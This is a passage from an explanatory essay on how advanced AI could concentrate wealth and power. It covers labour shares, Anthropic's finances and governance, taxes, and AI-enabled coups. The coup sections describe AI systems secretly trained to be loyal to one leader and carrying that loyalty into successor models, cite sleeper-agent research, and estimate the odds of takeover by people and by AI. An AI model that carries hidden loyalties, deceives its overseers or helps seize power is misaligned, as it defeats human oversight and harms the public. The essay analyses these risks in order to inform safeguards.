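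| 2 | 49% | 68% |
| 5 | 54% | 81% |

Capital does not seem to have been a close substitute for labour so far, at least in the United States, according to a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies cited by Trammell and Patel. More AI of a kind that still needs people to direct it would therefore tend to raise the labour share in the long run. The capital share would climb towards 80% only if AI enabled machines to do the work without people.

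Wages can rise even as labour's share of income falls. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI lowers the labour share whenever the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour is above 1, but it lowers wages only when the elasticity is above about 3. In the paper's main case, which lies between those values, workers gain less than the owners of AI. A 10% increase in AI capital raises output by 1.38% and wages by 0.35%, while the labour share falls by about 1%.

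*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) analyses how the distribution of income changes as AI improves. If AI remains a tool, or can do only some of the essential tasks by itself, human work stays scarce, and AI owners' share of total income rises for a while and then shrinks towards zero. If AI can do every essential task, labour's share goes to zero. The long-run gains then go to the owners of computers and robots, because AI software can be copied onto whatever hardware exists, so hardware becomes the bottleneck. AI developers may make large profits before that happens.

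### The dispute over the far future

In 2013 the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow for generations unless a war or some other shock interrupts it, because rich people save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because accumulating capital made labour scarcer relative to capital and raised wages, which limited inequality. They think he will be right if AI and robots replace labour, since accumulating capital would then no longer raise wages.

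In that world, small differences in returns would produce large differences in wealth over time. If a large fund earns 8% a year and a small saver earns 5%, and both reinvest everything, the fund grows 47-fold in fifty years and the saver's money grows 11-fold. Rich investors can already buy into fast-growing private companies that most people can't. In the United States, privately held companies' share of corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Someone born without capital could no longer catch up by working, and a family that spent its fortune could never earn it back.

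Other work supports part of this argument. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2019) built a theory in which automation affects people's wealth as well as their wages. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) explains that automation affects wealth through the gap between the return on wealth and the return needed just to maintain it, which generalises Piketty's mechanism.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht objects that capital's share of income can rise without reaching 100%. He argues that labour's share disappears only if machines can do everything people do, or if capital keeps growing without limit. Investors will keep adding machines only while each new one earns enough to cover its loss of value and reward them for waiting. Fast progress raises this threshold because new chips make older ones obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value every year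 and savers want a 3% return, each new machine has to earn 33% a year, however many machines there already are. If returns drop below that, accumulation stops, and the capital share might settle at 60% or 70%.

This is a good argument against the prediction that the owners of capital will receive everything. But obsolescence also means that the same money buys a better machine next year, which encourages investment, so Albrecht's 33% may overstate the obstacle. And extreme inequality doesn't require a capital share of 100%. With a capital share of 70%, the richest tenth in the earlier example would receive 58% of all income, up from 46% at the start.

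The technology analyst Ben Thompson also questions the forecast. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, he sees a contradiction in imagining that AI can do everything but property laws stay the same. Shares have value only while courts enforce ownership, and whoever controls such AI might ignore the courts. This makes a long age of peaceful dynasties less likely, but the alternative Thompson considers more likely is worse. Like Gawdat's interviewer Steven Bartlett, he also expects new kinds of work to appear, as they did when machines replaced farm labourers. But those machines could only farm, so they are a much better precedent for AI that does some jobs than for AI that does all of them.

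### Gaps between countries

For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones. They had plenty of workers and little equipment, so imported machines and methods quickly made their workers more productive. If machines no longer need workers, a large workforce will no longer attract investment. Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to slow or end, so that each country's wealth relative to the others roughly reflects how much capital it started with. Oil or minerals would help some countries, but natural resources account for only about 5% of the world's income, and foreigners own many of those in the developing world.

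Faster growth also widens the gap that a given delay creates. If two economies follow the same path two years apart, the leader is 4% larger when both grow by 2% a year, and 69% larger when both grow by 30%. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI will probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. At that pace, being a year behind would be like being more than ten years behind today. If a country got AI a year or two late, foreign firms could make everything its own firms sell better and more cheaply.

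A country that uses foreign AI still benefits from cheaper goods and services, but the profits go abroad. In the framework that Growiec and colleagues use, a country's people are equally worse off whether foreigners or an independent AI take those profits. Their options differ, however, because they can negotiate a tax treaty with a foreign government. American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, so most countries would lose these profits even if the American companies continued to compete fiercely.

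### Jobs and the labour share so far

The clearest signs of AI replacing workers concern young people, and they differ between countries. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that in the United States, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19% below that of their peers. In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, but the Banque de France found no discernible fall in total employment. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Head Topics reported in November 2026 that Canadian firms also hired fewer young people in jobs that have little to do with AI.

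The Canadian result is a reason for caution about the other two, because a weak economy or higher interest rates can also make firms stop hiring beginners. But the American and French comparisons are between exposed and less exposed jobs, and a general slowdown would not by itself produce a gap between them. AI is probably reducing the number of openings for young people in some occupations without yet reducing employment as a whole. This could still affect inequality later, because today's trainees will be the experienced staff of the 2030s.

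Figures for the labour share are harder to interpret. Growiec and colleagues cite a study by Minniti and others that found that AI development lowers the labour share in European regions. But a fall in the labour share doesn't always mean that machines have replaced workers. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* cites the economist Matthew Rognlie's finding that much of the measured rise in the capital share came from housing and from firms charging higher mark-ups over their costs. Higher rents, for example, raise the capital share without any automation. Mark-ups are more relevant to AI, because a few dominant companies could raise them even if their products replaced no workers.

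### Whether competition keeps prices down

Competition between developers should pass much of AI's value to its users. Open-weight models make this more likely, because anyone with enough hardware can offer them to customers. On Amazon's own coding test, its open-weight model Ergo passed 65% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85%, but Ergo cost a tenth as much, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). If these figures held for a customer's own tasks and checking the results cost little, the customer could try Ergo first, pay for Claude only when Ergo failed, and spend about 55% less than by using Claude for everything. Since the best open models trail the best closed ones by only months, a developer can charge much more than its rivals only for its newest models.

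Anthropic's accounts are the best public evidence on profits. The table's figures for the first three periods come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, and those for the last come from The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Loss per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $0.39 billion | $2.98 billion | $7.72 |
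| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion | $1.76 |
| January to June 2026 | $16.29 billion | $0.69 billion | $0.04 |
| July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | $0.57 billion | $0.03 |

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 but returned to a loss in the third. It spent $1.59 on computing for every dollar of revenue in 2025 and about 55 cents in the first half of 2026, based on figures in Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*. OpenAI's losses deepened over the same period.

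A company with a monopoly would normally make large profits, so these accounts are good evidence that no monopoly existed in 2026. They are weaker evidence about later years. Growiec and colleagues suspect that AI companies are charging low prices for now to grow quickly. Investors also expect Anthropic to earn much more than it has so far. At the price of its share offering in November, the company was worth about $1.1 trillion, not counting options and other claims to future shares. To give buyers 5% a year without further growth, it would have to earn $55 billion a year. It could do this by raising prices once rivals had dropped out, but a thin margin on a very large market might be enough. Anthropic's prospectus estimates the value of the world's knowledge work in 2025 at $40 trillion, and $55 billion is about 0.14% of that.

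High fixed costs are the main reason to expect fewer competitors. Suppose customers spend $100 billion a year on AI and running the models costs $50 billion, which leaves $50 billion to pay for developing them. If staying at the frontier costs each developer $20 billion a year, two developers can each make $5 billion in profit, but three would all lose money. Now suppose the two cut prices until only $30 billion is left after running costs. Neither covers its development costs, and when one gives up, the other makes $10 billion and can raise prices again. Strong competition can therefore lead to a monopoly, unless open models or new firms limit what the survivor can charge.

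AI companies face very high fixed costs. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to The Tech Portal. That is 13 years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest up to about $740 billion between them in 2026, going by figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026), after about $410 billion in 2025. Much of this money is borrowed. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds during the year, and the Bank of England has warned that stress in one part of this financing could spread to others, as Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). If demand is lower than expected, the richest companies could buy the data centres of those that fail.

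Several of the competitors also own shares in others. Amazon and Google each hold Anthropic shares worth more than $100 billion. Microsoft, Google's parent company Alphabet, and the chip companies Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and TSMC together bought another $26 billion of shares alongside the public offering. When a customer switches from Gemini to Claude, Google loses the sale but gets part of it back through its stake in Anthropic and the computing power it rents to the company. Google still has reasons to compete, but they are somewhat weaker than if it had no financial ties to Anthropic.

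The evidence so far fits a market that is competitive but may not stay so. Low AI prices would also do less for equality than they seem to. They move money from developers to users and, if those users are competing businesses, on to their customers. But businesses replace workers when AI becomes cheaper than wages, so competition that lowers the price of AI can also speed up the loss of labour income. People who own no assets would gain from cheaper services but could still lose their pay.

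### Who owns and controls the companies

Selling shares to the public spreads ownership. SpaceX, which had merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI, raised $75 billion this way in June 2026. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in November, according to *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026). OpenAI has postponed its offering until 2027 (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*).

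These offerings are partial evidence against Trammell and Patel's worry that the best investments will stay private. If Anthropic joins the Nasdaq-100 index, which could happen after 15 trading days, funds that copy the index must buy its shares, and many pension savers will then own some of the company. But the public could buy shares only once the company was worth more than $1 trillion, so earlier investors kept the gains up to that point. About 42% of Americans owned no shares of any kind in 2022.

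The new shareholders also get little control. Through a company they set up, Anthropic's seven founders hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that this share gives them no claim to profits. Each founder's ordinary shares, which number between 241 million and 245 million according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, are worth about $20 billion at the offering price. Together the founders own roughly 9% to 13% of the company, depending on how one counts shares it has promised but not yet issued.

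Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Doing so would not reduce their power, because they would keep the special share. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, the share lapses only if fewer than three founders remain in their joint company for 90 consecutive days, and then only after another 450 days.

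The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, limits the founders' power by electing four of the company's seven directors. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, so this check may be weaker than it looks. At SpaceX, Musk and other insiders hold shares with ten votes each, which gives Musk a clear majority of the votes. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation owns 26% of the company and can dismiss its directors, but most of the same people sit on both boards by design, as Gill Whitehead of the Oxford Internet Institute describes in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods' control over the future*.

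Founder control could protect the public if founders used it to refuse profitable but harmful business, but it could also let a handful of people turn wealth into political control. The outcome depends on the founders, and shareholders who disagree with them can do little except sell their shares.

### What taxes could change

Most rich countries raise much of their revenue by taxing wages, which would become a problem as labour's share of national income fell. A 30% tax on wages brings in 18% of national income if workers receive 60% of it, but only 6% if they receive 20%. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, therefore expect governments to rely more on consumption taxes, which are harder to avoid by moving a data centre.

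A tax on capital income would reduce inequality more directly. In the example with a capital share of 80%, suppose the government took a third of all capital income and divided it equally among everyone. The richest tenth would pay 18.7 points of national income in tax and get 2.7 points back, which would bring their share of national income back down from 62% to 46%. This assumes the tax wouldn't change how much people invest.

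Albrecht thinks taxing capital would greatly reduce investment and lower workers' wages. If savers insist on keeping 5% a year and the government takes half of their returns, they will invest only in machines that earn at least 10%. Firms then have fewer machines, each worker produces less, and wages fall. A worldwide tax would stop investors from moving their money abroad, but it wouldn't stop them from spending it instead of saving it. This objection is strong while most people live on wages. It weakens as the labour share shrinks, because people who earn almost nothing from work have little to lose in wages, though they would still lose some growth.

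Albrecht's objection also doesn't apply to every kind of profit. Korinek and Lockwood distinguish the normal return needed to persuade someone to invest from any profit above it, which economists call a rent. A company that would have built the same data centre for half the profit doesn't change its plans when the government taxes away the other half. If a few AI companies end up with market power, much of their profit will be rent, and governments could tax it heavily with little effect on investment. But rents are hard to recognise. Many investors in AI will lose everything, so a very high profit may be only the return needed to persuade people to take that risk.

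Rivalry between governments makes capital harder to tax. Each country can attract data centres by taxing them less than its neighbours do, and robots that need no local workers can go almost anywhere. Trammell and Patel add that fast growth would speed up capital's move to low-tax countries. An investor with equal holdings in two countries who puts all new money into the one with lower taxes would hold twice as much there as in the other after about a decade if returns are 5% a year, but within a year if they are 100%. For this reason, they want a progressive worldwide tax on capital, though they admit that one is unlikely.

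Growiec and colleagues expect a tax on the use of AI models to reduce inequality more in the short run than a general tax on capital would, because so few people own the models. But if income later shifts from the owners of software to the owners of chips and robots, the tax will raise less and less revenue. While people still do most of the consuming, Korinek and Lockwood would tax only the AI that consumers buy, since taxing firms' use of AI would discourage useful investment.

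### Public funds and pledged shares

Governments could also give people capital before the profits arrive. Under universal basic capital, everyone owns an equal part of a fund that holds shares in companies. Payments then grow with profits, whereas a basic income grows only if politicians keep raising it. Growiec and colleagues think people must not be able to sell their part of the fund, because inequality would then return. They describe a proposal in which large firms hand over some of their shares. The amount would depend on a firm's sales in the country, so the firm couldn't avoid it by moving its headquarters.

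The fund's choice of assets matters as much as its size. A fund of AI developers' shares would protect people if the developers kept the profits, but much less if the profits went to the makers of chips and robots. A broad fund is therefore safer than one that picks the most famous AI companies.

In October 2026 Anthropic said it would commit 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund. The fund might donate to charities or pay particular groups of people directly, but it may not use the shares for lobbying, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above an undisclosed level. With the founders' pledges and the matching of employees' donations, about 20% of the company's shares would go to public purposes.

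At the offering price, 5% of Anthropic was worth $55 billion to $75 billion, which is very large for a charity but small for a country. Shared equally among about 340 million Americans, it would come to a single payment of $160 to $220 each. If the fund kept the shares and paid out 4% a year, each person would get less than $9 a year.

The effect would be modest even if every company copied Anthropic. In the example with a capital share of 80%, a fund that owned 5% of all capital and paid its income equally to everyone would lower the richest tenth's share of national income from 62% to 59.6%. A fund that owned 20% would lower that share to 52.4%. To bring it back to 46%, a fund would need a third of all capital, which is far more than companies are likely to give voluntarily.

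The pledge is also less firm than a tax. *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund*, in Business Today, notes that the pledge needs shareholder approval, that the board can decide whether to make the extra 2% allocations, and that Anthropic has not announced who will qualify for money or when. Anthropic will own the fund, so nobody outside the company will have a legal right to a payment. Musk recommended in response that the shares be given directly to the public, which would solve that problem, although most people would be free to sell them.

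Competition discourages sharing wealth less than it discourages most other kinds of generosity. A company that gives away shares leaves its investors with a smaller part of the business, but it doesn't have to raise its prices or buy fewer chips, so its rivals gain little. Korinek and Lockwood recommend public funds, broad ownership of AI companies and advance promises to share exceptional profits because these measures work as insurance. They cost little if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology and pay out most if it makes its owners extraordinarily rich. They are cheapest to arrange early, while nobody knows which companies will win and their owners have less to give up. Korinek sits unpaid on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, but the company had no say in the analysis.

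## Whether competition prevents or produces rule by a few

Anthropic's founders hold a majority of its votes, but they can't arrest anyone, and courts can overrule them. Power concentration would remove such checks. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* adapts the sociologist Max Weber's definition of power as the ability to get the outcomes one favours even when others resist. By this definition, a prime minister who passes only popular laws may have little power even if he gets everything he wants.

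Power can be concentrated without lock-in, since people may still be able to take it back. Britain's government took control of people and property on an enormous scale during the Second World War, but voters still removed Winston Churchill from office in 1945.

### Why rulers have needed other people

In September 2026 Dean Ball, whose Strategic Futures team at OpenAI studies how free societies could adapt to AI, argued that AI might remove the oldest check on rulers, which is their need for other people's cooperation. Governments have depended on soldiers, officials and taxpayers. Autonomous weapons and AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, and taxes on data centres could replace taxes on wages. Ball thinks people could then lose their influence even if they kept voting.

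The argument applies to elected leaders too. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) argues that human limitations still constrained American presidents each time they expanded their power, and that AI removes those constraints. A president cannot personally supervise a large bureaucracy, but AI systems could check whether each of the bureaucracy's decisions matches the president's wishes.

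*On selectorate theory and the narrowing window* applies a theory from political science to the same problem. A ruler has to satisfy a "winning coalition", the people whose support keeps him in office. The theory predicts that the smaller this group is, the more he will neglect everyone else. Suppose $1 billion buys public services worth $1,000 to every citizen. A ruler who needs two million supporters could give them only $500 each in cash, so services are a better way to keep them loyal. If he needs only 10,000, he can give each of them $100,000, and they will prefer the money.

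People's leverage doesn't fall in proportion to the share of jobs that AI takes over. If a government needs both soldiers and the technicians who maintain its robots, the technicians could still stop the government after AI replaced every soldier. A few essential workers could have more bargaining power than a large army. But they would be easier to bribe, watch or imprison, so the public can't rely on them to defend its interests.

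### Rulers who already needed few people

Oil states offer a partial test, because a government funded by oil sales depends little on taxpayers. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that countries more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He also found some evidence that oil governments buy off demands for democracy with low taxes and generous spending, and that they use oil money to build up their security forces.

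Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the link between oil and authoritarian rule in 2011. Comparing different countries can mislead, since Saudi Arabia might have been an absolute monarchy even without oil. They instead followed countries over long periods, some from the nineteenth century, and found no general tendency for reliance on oil and minerals to make governments more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that foreign companies had kept much of the profit until governments nationalised their oil industries in the 1970s. They found that oil hindered democracy after nationalisation.

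The dispute isn't settled, but the reply suggests that who receives the money matters as well as how much there is. AI profits that go straight to a government would reduce taxpayers' political power more than profits that belong to many companies. The institutions a country had before the money arrived matter too. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and it has remained one.

Even a ruler with plenty of oil needs people who will use force. In January 2011 the Egyptian army announced that it would not fire on protesters, and President Hosni Mubarak resigned less than two weeks later. Bahrain's monarchy, which had recruited many of its police abroad, brought in Saudi troops that March, and its security forces crushed the protests. Foreign police have fewer ties to a local crowd than local conscripts do, and obedient robots would have none. Saudi Arabia's king announced about $130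 billion of domestic spending that spring, so he evidently thought his subjects could still cause trouble. A ruler who could replace the police as well as the taxpayers would therefore probably depend on his subjects even less than the rulers of oil states do.

### AI-enabled coups

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe in *AI-Enabled Coups* how one person or a small group might use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. They consider systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, cyberattack and political strategy, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers.

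A plotter could have a very large workforce. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate by Epoch AI that the largest AI company will have access to about 10²³ operations a second of computing power by 2030. Estimates for a human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, so if AI were as efficient as a brain, the company could run between

10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 1 million copies and 10²³ ÷ 10¹³ = 10 billion copies.

The range is wide because the comparison with brains is uncertain. Even a million expert workers who never sleep or resign would be a large staff for a conspiracy.

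The most direct route to rule by a few is to make AI loyal to a particular leader. A head of state could insist that military systems put his orders above the law. Davidson and colleagues expect armies to be cautious about fully autonomous weapons, but think competition could easily lead them to adopt the weapons before the safeguards are ready. Even without the army at first, a leader could use obedient AI in government offices to find opponents, censor them and spread propaganda until no election threatened him.

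AI could also have a hidden loyalty. A chief executive might order the AI systems that do a company's research to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would build the same loyalty into its successors, and an army might eventually buy one of them. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models with a hidden goal that they act on only when they get a chance. These demonstrations show that developers can hide harmful behaviour in a model, but not that a loyalty would survive several generations of training or stay secret while thousands of people used the model.

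The remaining route is exclusive access. Executives or officials could keep the most capable systems for themselves, citing security, and use them to design weapons or take over the army's existing robots. They might not need to control the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other units from intervening. Exclusive access would also make it easier to plant hidden loyalties that weaker systems couldn't detect.

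Davidson and colleagues want governments to buy military AI from several independent suppliers. Whether this helps depends on how much of the army a plotter needs to control. Suppose each supplier's systems have an independent 5% chance of containing a hidden loyalty. If one company supplies the whole force, there is a 5% chance that all of it is compromised. If four companies each supply a quarter, the chance that at least three are compromised is only about 0.05%, but the chance that at least one is compromised rises to 18.5%. Using several suppliers is much safer if the loyal units can stop the disloyal ones, but more dangerous if a quarter of the army is enough to seize the capital.

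Davidson and colleagues think the risk of rule by a few is significantly higher if one project leads the field, but still serious if several companies have similar systems. A president who commands the army needs only a model good enough to replace the people who might refuse orders, even if companies have models that are as good or better. No country can yet run its army without soldiers, and the researchers stress that their scenarios need AI far beyond the systems of 2025.

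After a coup, the new ruler could replace even his closest allies, and AI systems could go on pursuing his aims indefinitely. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* argues that people who gain power through AI will probably use their advantage to entrench themselves further. According to Davidson and colleagues, outsiders could prevent lock-in if the coup leaders control only one country, unless governments had made permanent treaties not to interfere with one another. Competition between states may make a coup more likely by pushing them to automate their armies quickly, but it also makes it less likely that one ruler will control the world forever. It may do little to help people in the country where the coup happens. North Korea's ruling family has stayed in power since the 1940s despite having much richer rivals.

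### The November 2026 estimates

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%. This is the most detailed recent estimate, and it assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. The essay comes from the newsletter of Forethought, the research organisation that also published the coup report, and "nonplus" is the username its author used to post it on the forum LessWrong.

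Presidents, prime ministers and dictators account for more than half of that figure. The two largest contributors are a dictatorship pulling ahead of democratic countries in AI and an elected leader joining forces with a top AI company. Scenarios in which a company leader takes power come to only about 8%, mainly because the company's own government can see the danger coming and has the means to stop it.

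These numbers are judgments, as nonplus acknowledges. They combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, and the ranges are wide. Small changes in the inputs can change the result a lot. If a route has four steps, each with a 50% chance, the whole route has a 6% chance. At 40% a step it has a 3% chance, and at 60% a 13% chance. Few people could say confidently whether 40%, 50% or 60% is right for a step such as generals accepting a president's control of their robots.

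The 23% also applies only if both assumptions are true, so it isn't an overall forecast. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that both were true would get 11.5%, plus any chance of the same outcome if either were false.

The ranking of governments above companies has a better basis than the total, because governments already have armies, courts and the power to tax. When Anthropic refused the Department of Defense's terms, the government threatened much of the company's business within days, which is some evidence for the ranking. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, gives a reason to doubt that governments will always be more powerful than companies. She argues that countries will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have them. A government that depended on one company for its defence might not dare to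 discipline that company.

The two largest routes also require different policies. A democracy worried about being overtaken has a reason to help its leading company move faster. But a government and company that work closely against a foreign rival are well placed to take power together at home.

### The case for many competing AIs

Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and science fiction writer born in Egypt under a dictatorship, considers concentrated power the greatest risk from AI. His *Two AI futures to choose from* compares a "singleton", a single superintelligence that its builders have supposedly made safe, with a "plural" world in which almost everyone has access to powerful AI. He thinks history strongly favours the plural world, and that anyone who wants to centralise AI should have to prove that doing so is necessary.

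In *Plural AI*, Naam (2026) supports this with an analogy to printing. In 1501 Pope Alexander VI argued that the Church had to control the presses because they could spread serious evils as well as useful books. Martin Luther later used printing to break the Church's authority over much of Germany. Naam takes this as a warning about powerful people who call a technology too dangerous for the public. The analogy is limited because AI could not only help people criticise their rulers, as printing did, but also give those rulers a substitute for soldiers.

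Naam also doubts that AI is a natural monopoly, because customers can switch models very easily. Unlike a social network, a language model doesn't become much more useful to a person when their friends join it. He thinks that competition between several closed models greatly reduces the risk, and that open-weight models reduce it further. He would like developers to use one another's AIs to look for faults, which might reveal a hidden loyalty that the company responsible did not want to find.

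Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, shares much of this outlook but is less sure that the balance would last. In a 2025 reply to the *AI 2027* scenario, he objected that the leading AI in the scenario rapidly gains economic and destructive power while everyone else's defences barely improve. He argued that if the public also has good AI, it can patch software, detect new diseases and resist manipulation. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), however, he worried that a world of many balanced AIs might be unstable. One program once ran more than 70% of the computers that validate Ethereum's transactions, and market competition alone did not bring its share below 45% until the community made a deliberate effort to reduce it.

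His worry applies to Naam's argument. Low switching costs keep a company from trapping its customers, but it can still be much better than its rivals. Equal access to models also doesn't give people equal power, because the number of copies they can run depends on how much computing power they have. A group that could afford 64 chips, roughly what a top open-weight model needs, would have about one chip for every 78,000 that Google owns, going by Epoch AI's estimate in H100 equivalents. Even if citizens pool their resources, a government can draw on those of a whole industry.

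Naam's checks also work only if the AIs differ enough to detect one another's faults. Models from competing companies already share biases because their training data is similar. If three AI systems inspect a fourth and all four make the same mistake, the inspections make people more confident in a system that is no safer.

A reader of Naam's comparison objected that diversity isn't good in itself, and asked him to imagine a wonderful diversity of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Naam has said he would change his mind if there were good reason to believe that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. Much of his disagreement with people who want central control is therefore about how dangerous a single model can be. He expects cyberattacks to get worse for a while, because attackers adopt AI faster than defenders do, but he thinks defence has the advantage in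 the long term. Even if he is right about software, defence may not have the advantage against engineered diseases, because people's immune systems can't be updated as quickly as software can.

### How rivalry can concentrate power

Competition can end with one project dominating the others. Davidson and colleagues expect that rising development costs could reduce the number of leading projects, and that the leader could pull far ahead once AI does AI research better than people. Cotra observed in June 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stayed within a few months of one another. She thinks the situation would be extremely precarious even without misaligned AI, especially if there is an intelligence explosion. If a company three months ahead suddenly began doing research ten times as fast, it could make 30 months' worth of progress at the old pace before its rivals reached the point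 where it sped up. If the rivals sped up too, they might never catch up, but they could still be too strong for the leader to dominate.

Foreign rivalry gives governments a reason to take control of AI companies. Leicht argues in *Locked Down* that nation states have kept their monopoly on force by absorbing one powerful technology after another, and will do the same with AI. He points to American officials who have considered restricting open models, have limited the newest systems to selected partners and have moved control of AI policy towards the intelligence agencies. He thinks these officials are reacting to real dangers rather than plotting. Although they often reverse half of their measures, some of the added control usually remains.

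Leicht therefore expects the state to take more control and wants security measures that also distribute some power. This seems more realistic than hoping that governments will ignore models that can attack power stations. But the people who would have to distribute the power gain from keeping it.

Rivalry may also reduce the public's influence without making anyone a dictator. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that societies have served human interests only because economies, states and cultures needed people to take part. Once machines do the work better, decision-makers come under pressure to reduce human involvement, and those who refuse lose out to competitors. For example, a ministry that has people judge benefit claims looks slow and expensive beside one that has automated the work. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could become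 effectively irreversible.

Their argument is strongest where organisations must be efficient to survive. Governments survive many inefficiencies, and voters have sometimes insisted on expensive ones, such as juries. A law that requires human judges also binds every court in the country, so no court gains by ignoring it. Rival armies find the pressure harder to resist, because no law binds both sides and the slower one may lose a war.

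Events in 2026 fit neither view completely. So far, competition has limited the companies more than it has limited the government, which has authority over all of them. American companies still compete with one another, and open-weight models have stayed only a few months behind, which is good evidence against the prediction that one developer would quickly dominate. Elon Musk's xAI merged with SpaceX, so there has been some consolidation. The trend towards state control is clearer than the trend towards consolidation, although the courts have blocked part of the government's action against Anthropic and the White House accord with the AI companies is voluntary.

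Competition among AI companies can help a president who wants an AI without scruples, because the president needs only one willing supplier and is more likely to find one among five companies than with only one. If there were only one company, its refusal would be a much stronger obstacle, but the company would also be best placed to seize power itself.

### How many controllers are safest

If fewer firms and states control capable AI, they can agree on a pause more easily, and there are fewer laboratories from which a dangerous model can escape or a spy can steal one. But there are also fewer people to stop a controller who wants to dominate the rest. Some people accept that risk because they think cheap weapons designed by AI would otherwise spread to anyone who wanted them.

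To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose the chance that somebody takes over is 30% divided by the number of controllers, and each controller has an independent chance of causing a catastrophe through a leak, an accident or an attack. The table gives the chance of a takeover, at least one catastrophe, or both.

| Number of controllers | If each has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe | If each has a 3% chance |
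|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.7% | 32.1% |
| 3 | 12.7% | 17.9% |
| 5 | 10.6% | 19.3% |
| 10 | 12.3% | 28.5% |
| 20 | 19.4% | 46.4% |

Moving from one controller to three helps in both cases. Beyond three, the best number depends on how dangerous each controller is, so better security at every laboratory would make it safe to have more of them. The table counts a takeover and a leak as equally bad, but a takeover may be worse. The world might recover from a terrible attack made with a stolen model, while a dictatorship might never end. Someone who gave more weight to permanent harm would accept more controllers and more leaks.

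The formula for a takeover also assumes that controllers oppose one another. Three company heads could instead divide the market and support the same president. A world with ten AI projects, each obeying one person, would still meet nonplus's definition of control by fewer than 25 people, however hard the ten competed. Competition protects the public only if each competitor's leader has to answer to others who can say no, such as courts, legislators, customers and employees.

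Dean Ball recommends a balance between concentrated and widely dispersed power. He argues that the American founders wanted to set power against power and never aimed for the greatest possible decentralisation. In his view, a society has the wrong balance if any malicious person can easily harm millions, or if one or a few companies control the economy. He works for one of the companies that such a balance would have to restrain, though he writes that the views are his own.

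Davidson and colleagues would give several independent bodies access to the strongest models, increase technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive, and make sure that no single person can direct enough military AI to stage a coup. They would avoid a single national project unless it was necessary to reduce other risks. These measures would let a country keep the number of laboratories small for security while dividing authority over what they build. A leader could later abolish the measures, but only in public and while he still needed other people's help.

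## Whether human control is more dangerous than independent AI

In its strongest form, Gawdat's claim is that AI is more dangerous under human control than it would be if it controlled people. Testing this claim requires comparing how likely each situation is to cause a disaster and how bad that disaster would be.

Takeovers are the easiest disasters to compare, because people have estimated the chance of both kinds. A few people can use AI to take over only if it obeys them. If f is the chance that AI takes over, and g is the chance that a few people take over when AI doesn't, then

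chance of a takeover by people = (1 − f) × g.

nonplus's estimate for g is about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives and obeys its controllers. If f is 50%, the chance of a takeover by people is 11.5%, so AI is more than four times as likely to take over. If f is 10%, the chance for people is 20.7%, about twice the chance for AI. The two chances are equal when f is about 19%.

### How likely AI is to take over

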